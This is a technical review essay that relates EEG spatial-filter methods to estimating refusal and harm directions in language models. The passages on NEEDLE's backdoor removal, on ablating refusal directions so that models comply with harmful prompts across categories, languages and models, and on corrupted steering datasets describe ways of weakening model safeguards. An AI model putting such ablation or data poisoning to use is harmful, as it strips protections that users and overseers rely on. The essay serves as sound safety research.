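*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses this second kind of contrast. Its method, NEEDLE, removes backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and activates with a hidden trigger. A backdoor's direction can overlap with refusal, so removing it can make the model less safe. To prevent this, NEEDLE protects a refusal subspace of four directions, built from refused and compliant answers to harmful prompts. The first direction is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of answer. The other three come from a singular value decomposition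 of the differences within individual pairs, after subtracting the average difference.

In one test on a small Gemma 3 model, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method with four directions reduced it to 5.8. This supports using several directions, but it doesn't show whether matching the prompts helps, because Kim and colleagues don't compare their subspace with one from unmatched prompts.

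Close matching should matter more for a subspace than for a single difference in means. Suppose half the refused answers and half the compliant ones concern weapons, and the rest concern fraud. The topics then cancel in the difference between the averages, however the answers are paired. But if a refused answer about weapons is paired with a compliant one about fraud, their difference also reflects the change of topic. Singular value decomposition extracts directions of variation across pairs, so it could include a topic direction in the refusal subspace. Pairing answers within one subcategory, such as two requests about the same kind of fraud, would prevent most of this error.

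Even when requests are well matched, their answers can differ in confounding ways. Refusals are often short and begin with stock phrases, while compliant answers tend to be longer and more detailed. NEEDLE averages activations over all the tokens in an answer, so its subspace may partly reflect these differences. Reading activations just before the answer begins would avoid differences in length, but the direction could still encode the opening words, as it did in Kazei's experiments.

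## When does it help to pool data from several sources?

A detector trained on one source of data may fail on another, so one option is to train it on several. In a brain-computer interface, the other sources are other people. For refusal directions, they could be other kinds of harmful request, other languages or other models. Pooling adds data, which reduces noise, but it also mixes in signals that may differ from the one a researcher wants.

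Pooling can work very well in EEG. In a study of 80 people, filters learned entirely from other people's data performed about as well as filters from a full calibration session. The evidence from language models is more mixed. A refusal direction from one language usually works in other languages that the model handles safely. But different kinds of refusal have clearly different directions, and directions from separate models don't share coordinates.

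### Three ways to use other people's data

The simplest method averages covariance matrices. For each class, it replaces the new user's estimate C with

C → (1 − λ)C + λC_others

where C_others is the average over other people and λ is between 0 and 1. This is shrinkage toward other people's data instead of toward the identity matrix. It assumes that people have similar covariance matrices, which is often false because their heads, electrode positions and brain rhythms differ.

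A second method gives more weight to people who resemble the new user, for example by weighting each person by the inverse of a KL divergence. Lotte and Guan instead use only a selected subset of people. Samek and colleagues consider careful weighting or selection essential when people differ a lot. But both require many other people to choose from and a reliable measure of similarity, which is hard to get when the new user has provided only a few trials.

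The third method keeps each person's data separate. It measures how well a set of filters separates the two classes for each person, and maximizes

(1 − λ) × (class divergence for the new user) + λ × (average class divergence for the others)

Suppose a filter's output has variances of 3 and 1 in the two classes for one person, and 1 and 3 for another. Averaging the two people's covariance matrices gives a variance of 2 in both classes, so the filter looks useless. But the divergence between the classes is 0.67 for each person, and these values add up instead of cancelling. A classifier trained on one person's data can then learn which class has the larger variance for that person.

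### Results from 80 people

Samek and colleagues compared these methods on the 80 beginners described earlier. They also tested a penalty that pulls the new user's filtered signals toward other people's signals for the same class. This method made fewer errors than CSP (p < 0.0001), but its advantage over averaging covariances was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

The person who gained most from this penalty had a strong artifact in one electrode. Nobody else's data contained it, so the penalty removed it from the filter. Some of the benefit may therefore come from correcting faulty recordings rather than from better knowledge of motor imagery.

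The most demanding test used λ = 1, so the filters were computed only from other people's data. Summing class divergences produced fewer errors than averaging covariances (p = 0.0004) or weighting them by similarity (p = 0.015). Replacing the KL divergence with beta divergence, which can give less weight to people whose data are unusual, improved the results further.

These filters did about as well as CSP filters trained on all 75 of the new user's calibration trials per class, and significantly better than CSP filters trained on fewer than 15. In every comparison, the classifier that followed the filters still learned from all 150 of the user's calibration trials. The result therefore shows that people can share spatial filters, but not that they can share a complete decoder or skip calibration.

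### The same plane with different axes

Samek and colleagues also showed in a simulation that pooling can miss a signal everyone shares. Each of five simulated people had 12 sources. Two of these differed between the classes and lay in the same plane for everyone, but each person's axes within that plane were rotated by a random angle of up to 45° in either direction. Each person also had two private sources that separated the classes slightly better than the shared ones.

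An example with two people shows the problem. For person 1, the first shared source has a variance of 1.5 in one class and 0.5 in the other, and the second source has the reverse. Person 2 has the same sources, but with the axes rotated by 45°. Along person 1's axes, person 2's variance is 1 in both classes, and only the correlation between the axes differs between the classes.

| Choice of filters | Divergence, person 1 | Divergence, person 2 | Total |
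|---|---|---|---|
| One of person 1's shared axes | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| One of person 1's private sources | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Both of person 1's private sources | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| The whole shared plane | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

A search for one filter at a time picks a private source first, because no single filter in the shared plane has a total divergence above 0.67. It then picks another private source and never finds the plane. A search for two filters together finds the plane immediately, since rotating the axes within the plane doesn't change its total divergence. In the full simulation too, the joint search recovered the shared plane almost perfectly as other people's data gained weight, while the one-at-a-time search didn't.

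In the real recordings, the joint search also made fewer errors than the one-at-a-time search when both used ordinary KL divergence and filters learned only from other people (p = 0.0001). With a strong enough setting of beta divergence, the two performed about equally.

Researchers usually compare refusal directions by their cosine, but a low cosine doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because two perpendicular directions can lie in the same plane. *Principal angles* are better because they compare whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If two people share a plane, both principal angles are zero, however different their axes are.

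This comparison requires several directions from each source. With only one from each, the principal angle is just the ordinary angle between the two vectors.

### When pooling should hurt

For a difference in means, we can calculate how similar two sources must be. Let the true differences for the two sources have the same length L and a cosine of c. Suppose an estimate from either source alone has an average squared error of E. Averaging the two estimates halves the noise to E/2, but moves the result away from the first source's true direction, adding a squared error of L²(1 − c)/2. Pooling therefore improves the estimate for the first source only if

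c > 1 − E/L²

In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, L² was 64, and E was also 64 with 128 prompts per class. Any second source with a positive cosine would help in that case. With 512 prompts per class, E falls to 16 and the cosine must exceed 0.75. With 2,048 prompts per class, the cosine must exceed 0.94. A source that helps a small study can therefore harm a larger one, at least if the two sources get equal weight.

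Pooling can also create a confound. Suppose 75% of the harmful prompts and 25% of the harmless ones are in Chinese, and the rest are in English. If ℓ is the difference between Chinese and English activations and r is the true harm direction, the pooled difference in means is r + 0.5ℓ. Harmless Chinese prompts would score as more harmful along it than harmless English ones. Computing the difference within each language and then averaging avoids this, just as summing class divergences compares each person only with themselves.

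Variance-ratio methods have a similar problem. Pooling two malicious collections with different averages adds variance along the direction between those averages. If the benign prompts come from only one collection, that direction can have a large variance ratio even if it is unrelated to harm. Subtracting each collection's average before pooling would prevent this.

It can be safer to share information about which directions to avoid than about which to use. In their work on changes between sessions, Samek and colleagues used other people's data only to find unstable directions for a new user's filters to avoid. They point out that removing a few wrong directions usually does little damage, because most of the space stays intact. Pulling a filter toward a few wrong directions can discard almost everything useful.

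### Different kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of prompts that models either should decline or decline by mistake. Six involve safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four contain requests that are unclear, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, and the last contains harmless prompts that look harmful. For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means between 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary benign ones.

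On Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The differences aren't just noise, because repeated samples from the same category usually gave cosines of about 0.98. (This figure is slightly too high for the smallest categories. They had only about 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 shared at least a quarter of them.)

A cosine of 0.98 between repeated samples implies that E/L² is about 0.02, so two categories would need a cosine of about 0.98 to benefit from equal pooling. No pair is that similar, even after allowing for the overlapping samples. So 32 prompts for one kind of refusal should give a better estimate of its direction than an equal mixture with another kind.

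The positive cosines are also weaker evidence of a common refusal signal than they seem, because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the averages for two unrelated categories and for the benign prompts form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the two category averages then have a cosine of 0.5. The average cosine among the ten categories was only a little higher, at 0.59.

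The 11 directions share some structure, so a few dimensions can describe much of their variety. The eigenvalues of the full cosine matrix imply that one axis accounts for about 61% of the directions' total squared length, and two axes for about 78%. If every cosine were 0.5, these figures would be 55% and 59%. The second axis mainly separates safety refusals from refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

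Steering supports the idea of a shared effect, most clearly at lower strengths. The direction for requests that treat the model as human, at strength 60, caused the same 66% over-refusal in Gemma as the crime direction at strength 30, and both made the model refuse nearly all harmful prompts. The two directions gave almost the same trade-off, though one needed twice the strength. At the highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of benign ones, which is less informative because the model was refusing nearly everything.

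The figures for weaker steering should be read with some caution. Half of the benign test prompts were ones that Gemma refuses without steering, yet at the lowest steering strength it refused only 20–29% of all the benign prompts. The researchers may have used a different test set for those runs.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing. The mixed directions are averages over five random samples.

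| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single category | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| Mixed, 3 prompts per category | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Mixed, 5 prompts per category | 27.0 | 29.6 | 43.3 |
| Mixed, clear refusals only | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Curated prompts from one dataset | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

Simple mixing helped a lot on Gemma, made little difference on Llama and did much worse than the best single category on Qwen. Adding more prompts per category made the results worse on all three models. Choosing short questions that the model had clearly refused helped more than mixing alone, and a curated set from a single dataset did about as well or better.

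The researchers conclude that a mixed-source direction broadly suppresses refusal, and report 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% for the three models. But the Qwen figure matches the result for the curated single-source direction, and the other two match the best result from the five samples of clear refusals. The mixed directions also used the curated set's benign prompts, while the single-category directions used their own, so some of the gain may come from the benign prompts. The results show that the choice of prompts matters a great deal, but they are weak evidence that mixing sources causes the gain.

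### Different languages

The case for pooling looks stronger across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed refusal directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai, and tested them on 572 harmful prompts per language.

Removing the English refusal direction made every model tested comply with many more harmful requests in every language. In the three models studied most closely, removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all languages. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of transfer between English and Chinese in a model that generates text by filling in masked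 tokens, so the effect isn't limited to models that write one token after another.

Yoruba was the main exception. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in languages other than English. Two languages can share a refusal direction even though the model activates it less reliably in one of them.

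In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied this weakness in 18 languages, grouped by how much training data is available. They trained linear probes to detect harm in each language and compared the subspaces spanned by the probes' weights. The first principal angle between a language's subspace and the English one was 40–65° for languages with plenty of data, such as Spanish and Chinese. For those with the least, such as Yoruba and Zulu, it was about 85–90°, which is close to what unrelated directions would give.

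Ifebi and colleagues also looked for five perpendicular refusal axes. The first separated harmful from harmless prompts in most languages, but hardly at all in those with the least data. The other four barely separated them outside English and sometimes reversed the separation. A defence that adds several English refusal directions could therefore help less in other languages than its English results suggest. But they fitted these axes to stored activations and didn't test whether changing the activations along them affects refusals.

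Wang and colleagues found parallel refusal directions across languages, while Ifebi and colleagues found harm subspaces at least 40° apart. The difference may partly reflect the distinction between harm and refusal, but the studies also compared different kinds of vector. The first compared differences in means, which are patterns, and the second compared probe weights, which are filters. Suppose one language behaves like the earlier noise example, with s + n in channel 1 and n in channel 2, and another is the same except that channel 2 has −n. Both have the same pattern, but their best filters are (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are perpendicular because they cancel the noise differently. Languages could therefore share a harm direction but need different detectors.

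Sampling noise may also increase the angles, since each probe learned thousands of weights from at most 385 pairs of prompts. Comparing two probes trained on separate halves of the English data would show how large an angle noise alone produces. Neither explanation accounts for the failures in Yoruba and Zulu, where even new probes trained on each language performed close to chance in the later layers.

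Pooling the difference in means looks reasonable for languages that a model handles well, but a detector may still need data from each language to learn which noise to cancel. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found a similar limit for steering vectors meant to improve multilingual performance. The vectors transferred better between two languages the more similar the languages' activations were.

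### Separate models

Pooling across models is harder because their coordinates don't correspond. Two models may also have different numbers of coordinates and layers, so we can't compute the cosine between their refusal directions without first translating one direction into the other model's space.

Researchers can learn the translation by running the same prompts through both models. If x is an activation in the first model, they fit a matrix A and a constant c so that Ax + c is close to the second model's activation. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels:

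(A(x + v) + c) − (Ax + c) = Av

The translated steering vector is therefore Av.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) tested transfer between models using vectors that remove refusal from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The original vectors came from 128 ordinary and 128 harmful prompts. Vectors translated in either direction between the two models had about the same effect as ones computed in the model itself. The test averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength and used two models from one family, so it shows that transfer can work but not how often.

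*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead fits the matrix without prompts, by matching the output vectors that two models use to predict the same tokens. Steering vectors mapped this way from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion model usually had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. The method requires the two models' output vectors to have a similar geometry, which is more likely for models from the same family.

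Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, also learned which layers of the two models correspond. Their method, MATCHA, approximates each layer of the target model as a weighted mixture of the source model's layers, then translates the result with a small network. They trained it on about 1,000 conversations for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families.

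The best mixtures usually combined neighbouring layers, and restricting each target layer to one source layer made the translation worse. For models of similar size, MATCHA scored 0.83 on one nearest-neighbour test, compared with 0.73 for a version that matched layers by relative depth. MATCHA also transferred a hallucination probe and a steering intervention better than the alternatives.

These studies show that separate models can share tools, but they don't pool data from several models to get a better direction. There may be little reason to do so, because running another few hundred prompts through an open model takes little effort, whereas each new EEG trial takes up a user's time. MATCHA needed more prompts to learn a translation than Arditi and colleagues needed to compute a refusal direction from scratch. Translation would be more useful if directions were harder to find, or if researchers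 lacked labelled harmful prompts but had plenty of ordinary text.

### A broader set of benign images

CARE tests pooling only for benign data. Fu and colleagues added 500 Flickr images to the usual COCO photographs and measured general performance again.

| Benign images | ScienceQA | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 81.81% | 82.24% | 61.40% |
| COCO and Flickr | 82.33% | 83.50% | 63.79% |

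The variance ratio suggests why this could help. Suppose a direction has a variance of 4 on malicious inputs and 1 on COCO images, giving a ratio of 4. CARE might remove it. If the direction's variance on the new images is 9, an equal mixture of the new and COCO images has a variance of 5 (assuming equal means), and the ratio falls to 0.8. CARE would then keep the direction, because ordinary images also vary along it.

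All three scores rose, but only slightly. The MMBench gain is two or three questions out of 200, and the MM-Vet test had only 100. The extra images also increased the sample size, which by itself makes the benign covariance estimate less noisy. Adding another 500 COCO images would separate the effects of more data and more variety.

The added variety may have been modest too, since COCO's photographs also came from Flickr. Charts, screenshots and documents would be a harder test, because many attacks place text inside images and a defence needs to distinguish those from ordinary images with text. Fu and colleagues didn't report attack success or over-refusal with the broader set. A larger benign variance makes CARE less likely to remove a direction, so some of the improvement in general performance could come with weaker protection.

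## How much damage do artifacts do, and do robust divergences prevent it?

A few extreme values can distort a filter even when it is fitted to a lot of data. One loose electrode can produce more variance than all the ordinary trials combined, and CSP is especially vulnerable because it selects directions with unusual variance. Language models also produce extreme values, and some prompts in a contrast set may be mislabeled.

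Robust divergences limit the influence of any one trial. In EEG, they made the decoder work for one person with a faulty electrode, but the average benefit was small. In language models, a difference in means seems to tolerate 10–20% bad examples without any special treatment. Methods that use variances or combine many tokens are at greater risk, but for these, leaving out the tokens that cause the trouble is usually simpler than using a robust divergence.

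### One bad value among 128

Replacing one of 128 values near 1 with 1,000 raises the mean by 999/128, or about 8, and the variance by about 999²/128, or 7,800. The error in the mean grows in proportion to the bad value, while the error in the variance grows with its square.

Suppose these values are one coordinate of 128 harmful activations, and the true difference in means has length 8, as in the earlier example. With an error of 8 at right angles to it, the estimated difference has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one, so it is still usable. But if the coordinate normally has a variance of 1, CSP would give it a ratio of about 7,800 and rank it far above a real direction with a ratio of 4. If the bad value were in the harmless group, the ratio would be about 1/7,800, and a method that keeps both ends of the eigenvalue list would still select the coordinate.

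### How beta divergence limits a bad trial

CSP averages the covariance matrices of all trials before comparing the classes, so one extreme trial can dominate the average. Samek, Blythe and colleagues, in *Robust Spatial Filtering with Beta Divergence*, instead pair each trial of one class with a trial of the other, compute a divergence for each pair, and look for filters that maximize the sum. They also replace the KL divergence with beta divergence. For distributions f and g and β > 0, this is

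D = (1/β) ∫ (f^β − g^β) f − (1/(β + 1)) ∫ (f^(β+1) − g^(β+1))

As β approaches 0, (f^β − g^β)/β approaches log f − log g, and the second integral approaches 0 because f and g both integrate to 1. This leaves ∫ f log(f/g), the KL divergence. A larger β gives less weight to values that are improbable under the distributions, such as outliers.

Gamma divergence is a related measure that takes the logarithms of similar integrals before combining them. Another is the Bhattacharyya distance, −log ∫ √(fg), which is zero when the distributions f and g are identical and grows as they overlap less.

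Suppose a filter's output has variances of 4 and 1 in an ordinary pair of trials, and an artifact raises the first variance to 10,000 in one pair. For zero-mean Gaussians, with each divergence summed in both directions, the values are:

| Measure | Ordinary pair | Pair with artifact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.125 | 4,999 | 4,444 |
| Beta divergence, β = 1 | 0.066 | 0.277 | 4.2 |
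| Gamma divergence, γ = 1 | 0.223 | 3.91 | 17.5 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.112 | 1.96 | 17.5 |

With KL divergence, the bad pair counts as much as 4,444 ordinary ones. With beta divergence it counts as much as four, and a larger artifact would hardly change that, because the value levels off at 0.28. Gamma divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance keep growing, but only with the logarithm of the variance. (They have the same ratio because, for zero-mean Gaussians, this gamma divergence is exactly twice the Bhattacharyya distance.)

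Beta divergence depends on the units. If both variances become 100 times larger, its value at β = 1 falls to a tenth, while the other three measures don't change. Activations differ in scale between layers, so gamma divergence might suit them better. This suggestion rests only on a calculation, though, and Samek and colleagues left other divergences to future work.

### Testing it on 80 beginners

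In a simulation, Samek and colleagues added artifacts to random electrodes and trials. The more artifacts they added, the further CSP's filter was from the correct one. Summing divergences with a very small β gave an even larger error than CSP, while larger values of β reduced the error. So the benefit comes from giving outliers less weight, not from comparing the trials separately.

They then used the recordings from the 80 beginners described earlier, without rejecting any bad trials or electrodes. Each method computed six filters from 62 electrodes. They chose β from 15 values between 0 and 5 by cross-validation on the calibration trials.

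In one-sided tests, beta divergence led to fewer errors than plain CSP (p = 0.0005), CSP with automatic shrinkage (p = 0.018), and CSP with a robust covariance estimate (p = 0.041). The robust estimate uses only the part of the data with the least spread.

Beta divergence had a slightly lower mean error rate than the robust covariance estimate, 29.3% compared with 30.2%, according to the researchers' reply to reviewers on NIPS's page for *Robust Spatial Filtering with Beta Divergence*. About half of that gain came from one of the 80 people, whose error fell from 48.6% to 11.0%, which lowered the average by 0.47 points. This one large improvement doesn't distort the p-values, because the test uses ranks. One reviewer called the average improvement limited, given the large increase in computing time. The researchers replied that their method helps when the data contain large artifacts and doesn't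 necessarily help otherwise.

### Subject 74

The large improvement was in subject 74, whose most important CSP filter concentrated on a single electrode, FFC6, which had a strong artifact in one trial. With KL divergence, the term for that trial was more than 1,800 times the average for the other trials. The robust covariance estimate didn't help at any setting, and the error rate stayed above 48%, close to guessing.

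A trial this extreme should be easy to find and delete. The experiment doesn't compare beta divergence with deleting the trial, so it shows that beta divergence can replace manual cleaning but not that it works better.

In their journal paper, Samek and colleagues returned to subject 74 and used beta divergence differently. They put it inside the penalty on change described earlier, which compares each trial with its class average. With the penalty strength λ at 0.5, the results were:

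| β in the penalty | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% |
| Above 0 | 34.9% |
| Below 0 | 13.8% |

A negative β worked best here, whereas the earlier method needed a positive one. The earlier method maximizes the sum of the trial terms, so a huge term pulls the filter toward the faulty electrode and should count for less. Because the penalty is subtracted, a huge term in it pushes the filter away from that electrode, so it should count for more. A positive β shrinks that term and makes the electrode look stable.

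An example shows why the ordinary KL penalty (β = 0) was too weak. Suppose a filter on the faulty electrode has a variance of 10,000 in one of the 75 trials in class 1, and a variance of 1 in every other trial of both classes. The average variance in class 1 is then 134, and the divergence between the classes is 66. The bad trial adds about 35 to the sum of the penalty terms, but the penalty is the average over all 150 trials, which is only 1.2. With λ = 0.5, this filter scores 32, while a good filter with stable variances of 4 and 1 scores 0.56.

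With a negative β, the bad trial's term can grow without limit, as it does in this example when β falls toward −0.013. Samek and colleagues used the lowest β that each person's data allowed, so the artifact could dominate the penalty.

The best β also depends on the kind of change. In another simulation, a low β made the penalty respond mainly to one abrupt change, while a high β made it respond more to gradual change. A low β therefore suits an abrupt problem such as a loose electrode, and a higher β suits a gradual one such as growing fatigue.

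### Massive activations in language models

Some activations in language models are as extreme as the artifacts a loose electrode causes in a brain recording. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes *massive activations*, in which a few coordinates of a few tokens are orders of magnitude larger than normal. One or two early blocks add these values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late blocks cancel them. Researchers often look for harm directions in those same middle layers.

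The affected tokens, usually including the first one, tend to become *attention sinks*, which attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations work like extra built-in parameters. Although these activations are artifacts for someone estimating a harm direction, they are not faults in the model.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured first-token activations that became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. They also proved that such a token must dominate a singular value decomposition. Put the activations of one prompt in a matrix with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest singular value σ then satisfies

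σ² ≥ M + aR

where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. If the first activation has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 10, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900. One direction therefore accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length. A principal component analysis of all tokens would mostly find the first token.

Reading only the last token avoids most of this problem. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports the lengths of last-token activations for 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation was only 2–8% of the mean in all but the earliest layers, though lengths varied more in some layers of Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS-20B. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much more variation when it pooled all prompt tokens, because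 typical length differs by position. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the lengths of 500 differences within contrast pairs followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, which suggests that extreme lengths are rare.

Averaging over a whole prompt can turn a massive activation into a confound. The first token can't attend to later ones, so its activation is the same in every prompt that starts with the same token. If one of its coordinates is 1,000, it adds 50 to that coordinate's average in a 20-token prompt and 40 in a 25-token prompt. If harmful prompts had 20 tokens and harmless ones had 25, the difference in means would contain a spurious component of 10, larger than the true difference of 8 in the earlier example. An average over tokens, like the one Xenos and colleagues use, should therefore leave out the first token.

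### Spikes on image tokens

In vision-language models, image tokens can have massive activations too. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found them in LLaVA-1.5-7B at coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same two as in its base language model. Which image tokens have them depends on the image, so one can't remove them by dropping a token at a fixed position.

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, searched for such spikes in 25 vision-language models, using 300 ordinary photographs per model. They counted a value as a spike if it was at least 1,000 times the typical size in its layer. Ten models had spikes, on 1.7% to 100% of the images. The other fifteen had none, but their values still reached up to 877 times the typical size, which could distort a variance badly.

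The spikes were also very sensitive to small changes in the image. Common corruptions created or moved spikes more often than they removed them. In nine of the ten models, an attack could create or remove a spike by changing each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255. In one example, the largest value rose from 204 to 19,628 times the typical size, but the model still answered "cheese". Across the models, yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93–100% of attempts.

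Artifacts could be a serious problem for a method like CARE if its malicious images have been altered and its benign images haven't. Suppose 5 of 128 malicious images have a spike of 5,000 in one coordinate, no benign image has one, and the coordinate's ordinary variance is 1. The variance ratio would be nearly a million, so CSP would rank that coordinate first, even though it would indicate altered pixels rather than harmful content. No one has shown that this happens in CARE, but it would be easy to check by measuring the largest coordinates on both sets of images.

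Ngnawé and colleagues also found the input direction that triggers a spike and removed it just before the layer that writes the extreme value. This eliminated spikes on unaltered images in six of the ten models and preserved the outputs of eight. Leaving out the affected tokens would be simpler for someone who only wants to estimate a direction.

### Wrong labels and unrefused prompts

Some artifacts come from the contrast set itself. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares the labels in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, with new human judgements. Annotators agreed with the original label for 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% were labelled safe but judged harmful, and 12.3% were labelled harmful but judged safe. These appear to be shares of all prompts, since they add up to 100%. More than a quarter of a contrast set built from these labels might therefore be in the wrong group, although disagreement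 doesn't prove that the original label was wrong.

If a share q of each group belongs in the other group, the difference in means becomes 1 − 2q times its true value. Its direction stays the same, but its length falls to 60% of the true value when 20% of each group is mislabeled, and to 20% when 40% is. The sampling noise doesn't shrink. In the earlier example with 128 prompts per class, where the signal and the noise both had length 8, 20% wrong labels would reduce the cosine with the true direction from 0.71 to 0.51.

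Mixing the groups also brings variance ratios closer to 1. If two groups have variances of 4 and 1 along a direction and the same mean, mixing 20% of each group into the other gives variances of 3.4 and 1.6, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1.

Harmful prompts that the model accepts have the right label for a harm direction but the wrong one for a refusal direction. Suppose the harm and refusal signals are perpendicular and equally strong, and the model accepts 20% of the harmful prompts. The difference in means then contains the full harm signal but only 80% of the refusal signal, so it tilts about 6° toward harm. The tilt grows as the model accepts more harmful prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping examples according to whether the model refused.

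### How much corruption can steering tolerate?

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They computed difference-in-means steering vectors for six behaviours, such as seeking power or resisting correction, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 800 contrast pairs and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in three ways.

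Replacing examples with random characters had little effect. The vector became shorter but kept almost exactly the same direction.

Swapping the labels within pairs did more damage, mainly when it affected more than 20% of the pairs. Again, the vector's length shrank much more than its direction changed, as the calculation above predicts. Anderson and colleagues had tuned the steering strength on clean data and didn't adjust it for the shorter vectors. They point out that retuning the strength would undo most of the damage.

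Of the three kinds of corruption, replacing pairs with examples of another behaviour was the worst, because it changed the direction and could also induce the other behaviour. For example, mixing examples of resisting correction into the data for coordinating with other AIs, a behaviour with an opposing vector (cosine −0.67), weakened the intended behaviour and strengthened the injected one. This kind of corruption could go unnoticed, since a moderate amount leaves the intended behaviour mostly intact. Scores on a small general-knowledge test hardly changed under any of the three.

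Steering was mostly robust to corruption of up to 10–20% of the data. None of the six behaviours tested was refusal of harmful requests, so this range is only a reasonable guess for refusal directions. Most tests scored the model's preference between two fixed answers. Scores for free-form answers broadly agreed with these but were noisier.

### When robust means help

Anderson and colleagues also replaced the ordinary means with robust ones. An estimator by Lee and Valiant worked best. It finds the central part of the data from the ordinary mean, gives points outside it less weight the further away they are, and averages again. With random text, it matched the clean data at up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it came close except at 40% corruption. It also removed most of the effect of injecting an opposing behaviour, and it did almost no harm when the data were clean.

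The robust estimator was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. One test mixed power-seeking examples into wealth-seeking data. The vectors for these two behaviours have a cosine similarity of 0.77. The robust vector ended up closer to the injected behaviour than the ordinary difference in means did, because the estimator treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers.

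Most of the other robust estimators gave nearly the same result as the ordinary mean, and one of them often found no outliers. The results changed little with about 8,000 examples instead of 800, so small samples can't be the whole explanation.

Distances in high dimensions may explain part of it. If an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with a variance of 1, a typical activation lies 64 units from its class mean, give or take 0.7. With a class difference of length 8, a mislabelled activation lies √(64² + 8²) = 64.5 units away, well within the normal range, so an estimator that looks for distant points would miss it. With 50 dimensions, the distances would be about 7 and 11, and the mislabelled point would be much easier to find. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates, so they should fall between these cases.

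The choice of robust mean matters too. *RoPoLL* (2026), which combines scores from several AI judges, describes three common options. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The trimmed mean discards the points furthest from the ordinary mean and averages the rest. The geometric median treats each vector as a whole and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

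A coordinate-wise median can miss an outlier that looks normal in every coordinate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that corrupting a share ε of the data in d dimensions can move the mean by about ε√d in a direction that may not be obvious. Suppose 5% of the activations move by one standard deviation in each of 4,096 coordinates. The mean moves by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2, and the coordinate-wise median still moves by 2.8. But the corrupted activations lie about 90 units from the centre instead of 64. A trimmed mean would easily remove them, but it would miss the mislabelled activations in the previous example.

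### Why density weights need few dimensions

Beta divergence works well for EEG partly because the filters reduce the data to about six dimensions. When researchers use it to fit a Gaussian, each point gets a weight proportional to its density raised to the power β, which is

weight ∝ exp(−β × distance² / 2)

Distance here is measured in standard deviations. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the squared distance averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d). Two perfectly ordinary points whose squared distances differ by one standard deviation therefore have weights that differ by a factor of

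exp(β√(2d) / 2)

With β = 0.5, this is 2.4 in 6 dimensions and about 7 billion in 4,096. In a sample of 128 prompts, one or two that happened to lie slightly closer to the centre would receive nearly all the weight in the estimate.

A smaller β fixes this but makes the method less robust. Bringing the factor back to 2.4 in 4,096 dimensions requires a β of about 0.019. An error of 10 standard deviations in one coordinate adds 100 to a point's squared distance. In 6 dimensions with β = 0.5, this reduces the point's weight to almost nothing, but in 4,096 dimensions with β = 0.019, the point keeps 38% of its weight. A point with an error of 1,000 standard deviations would still get no weight, but it is easy to find without beta divergence.

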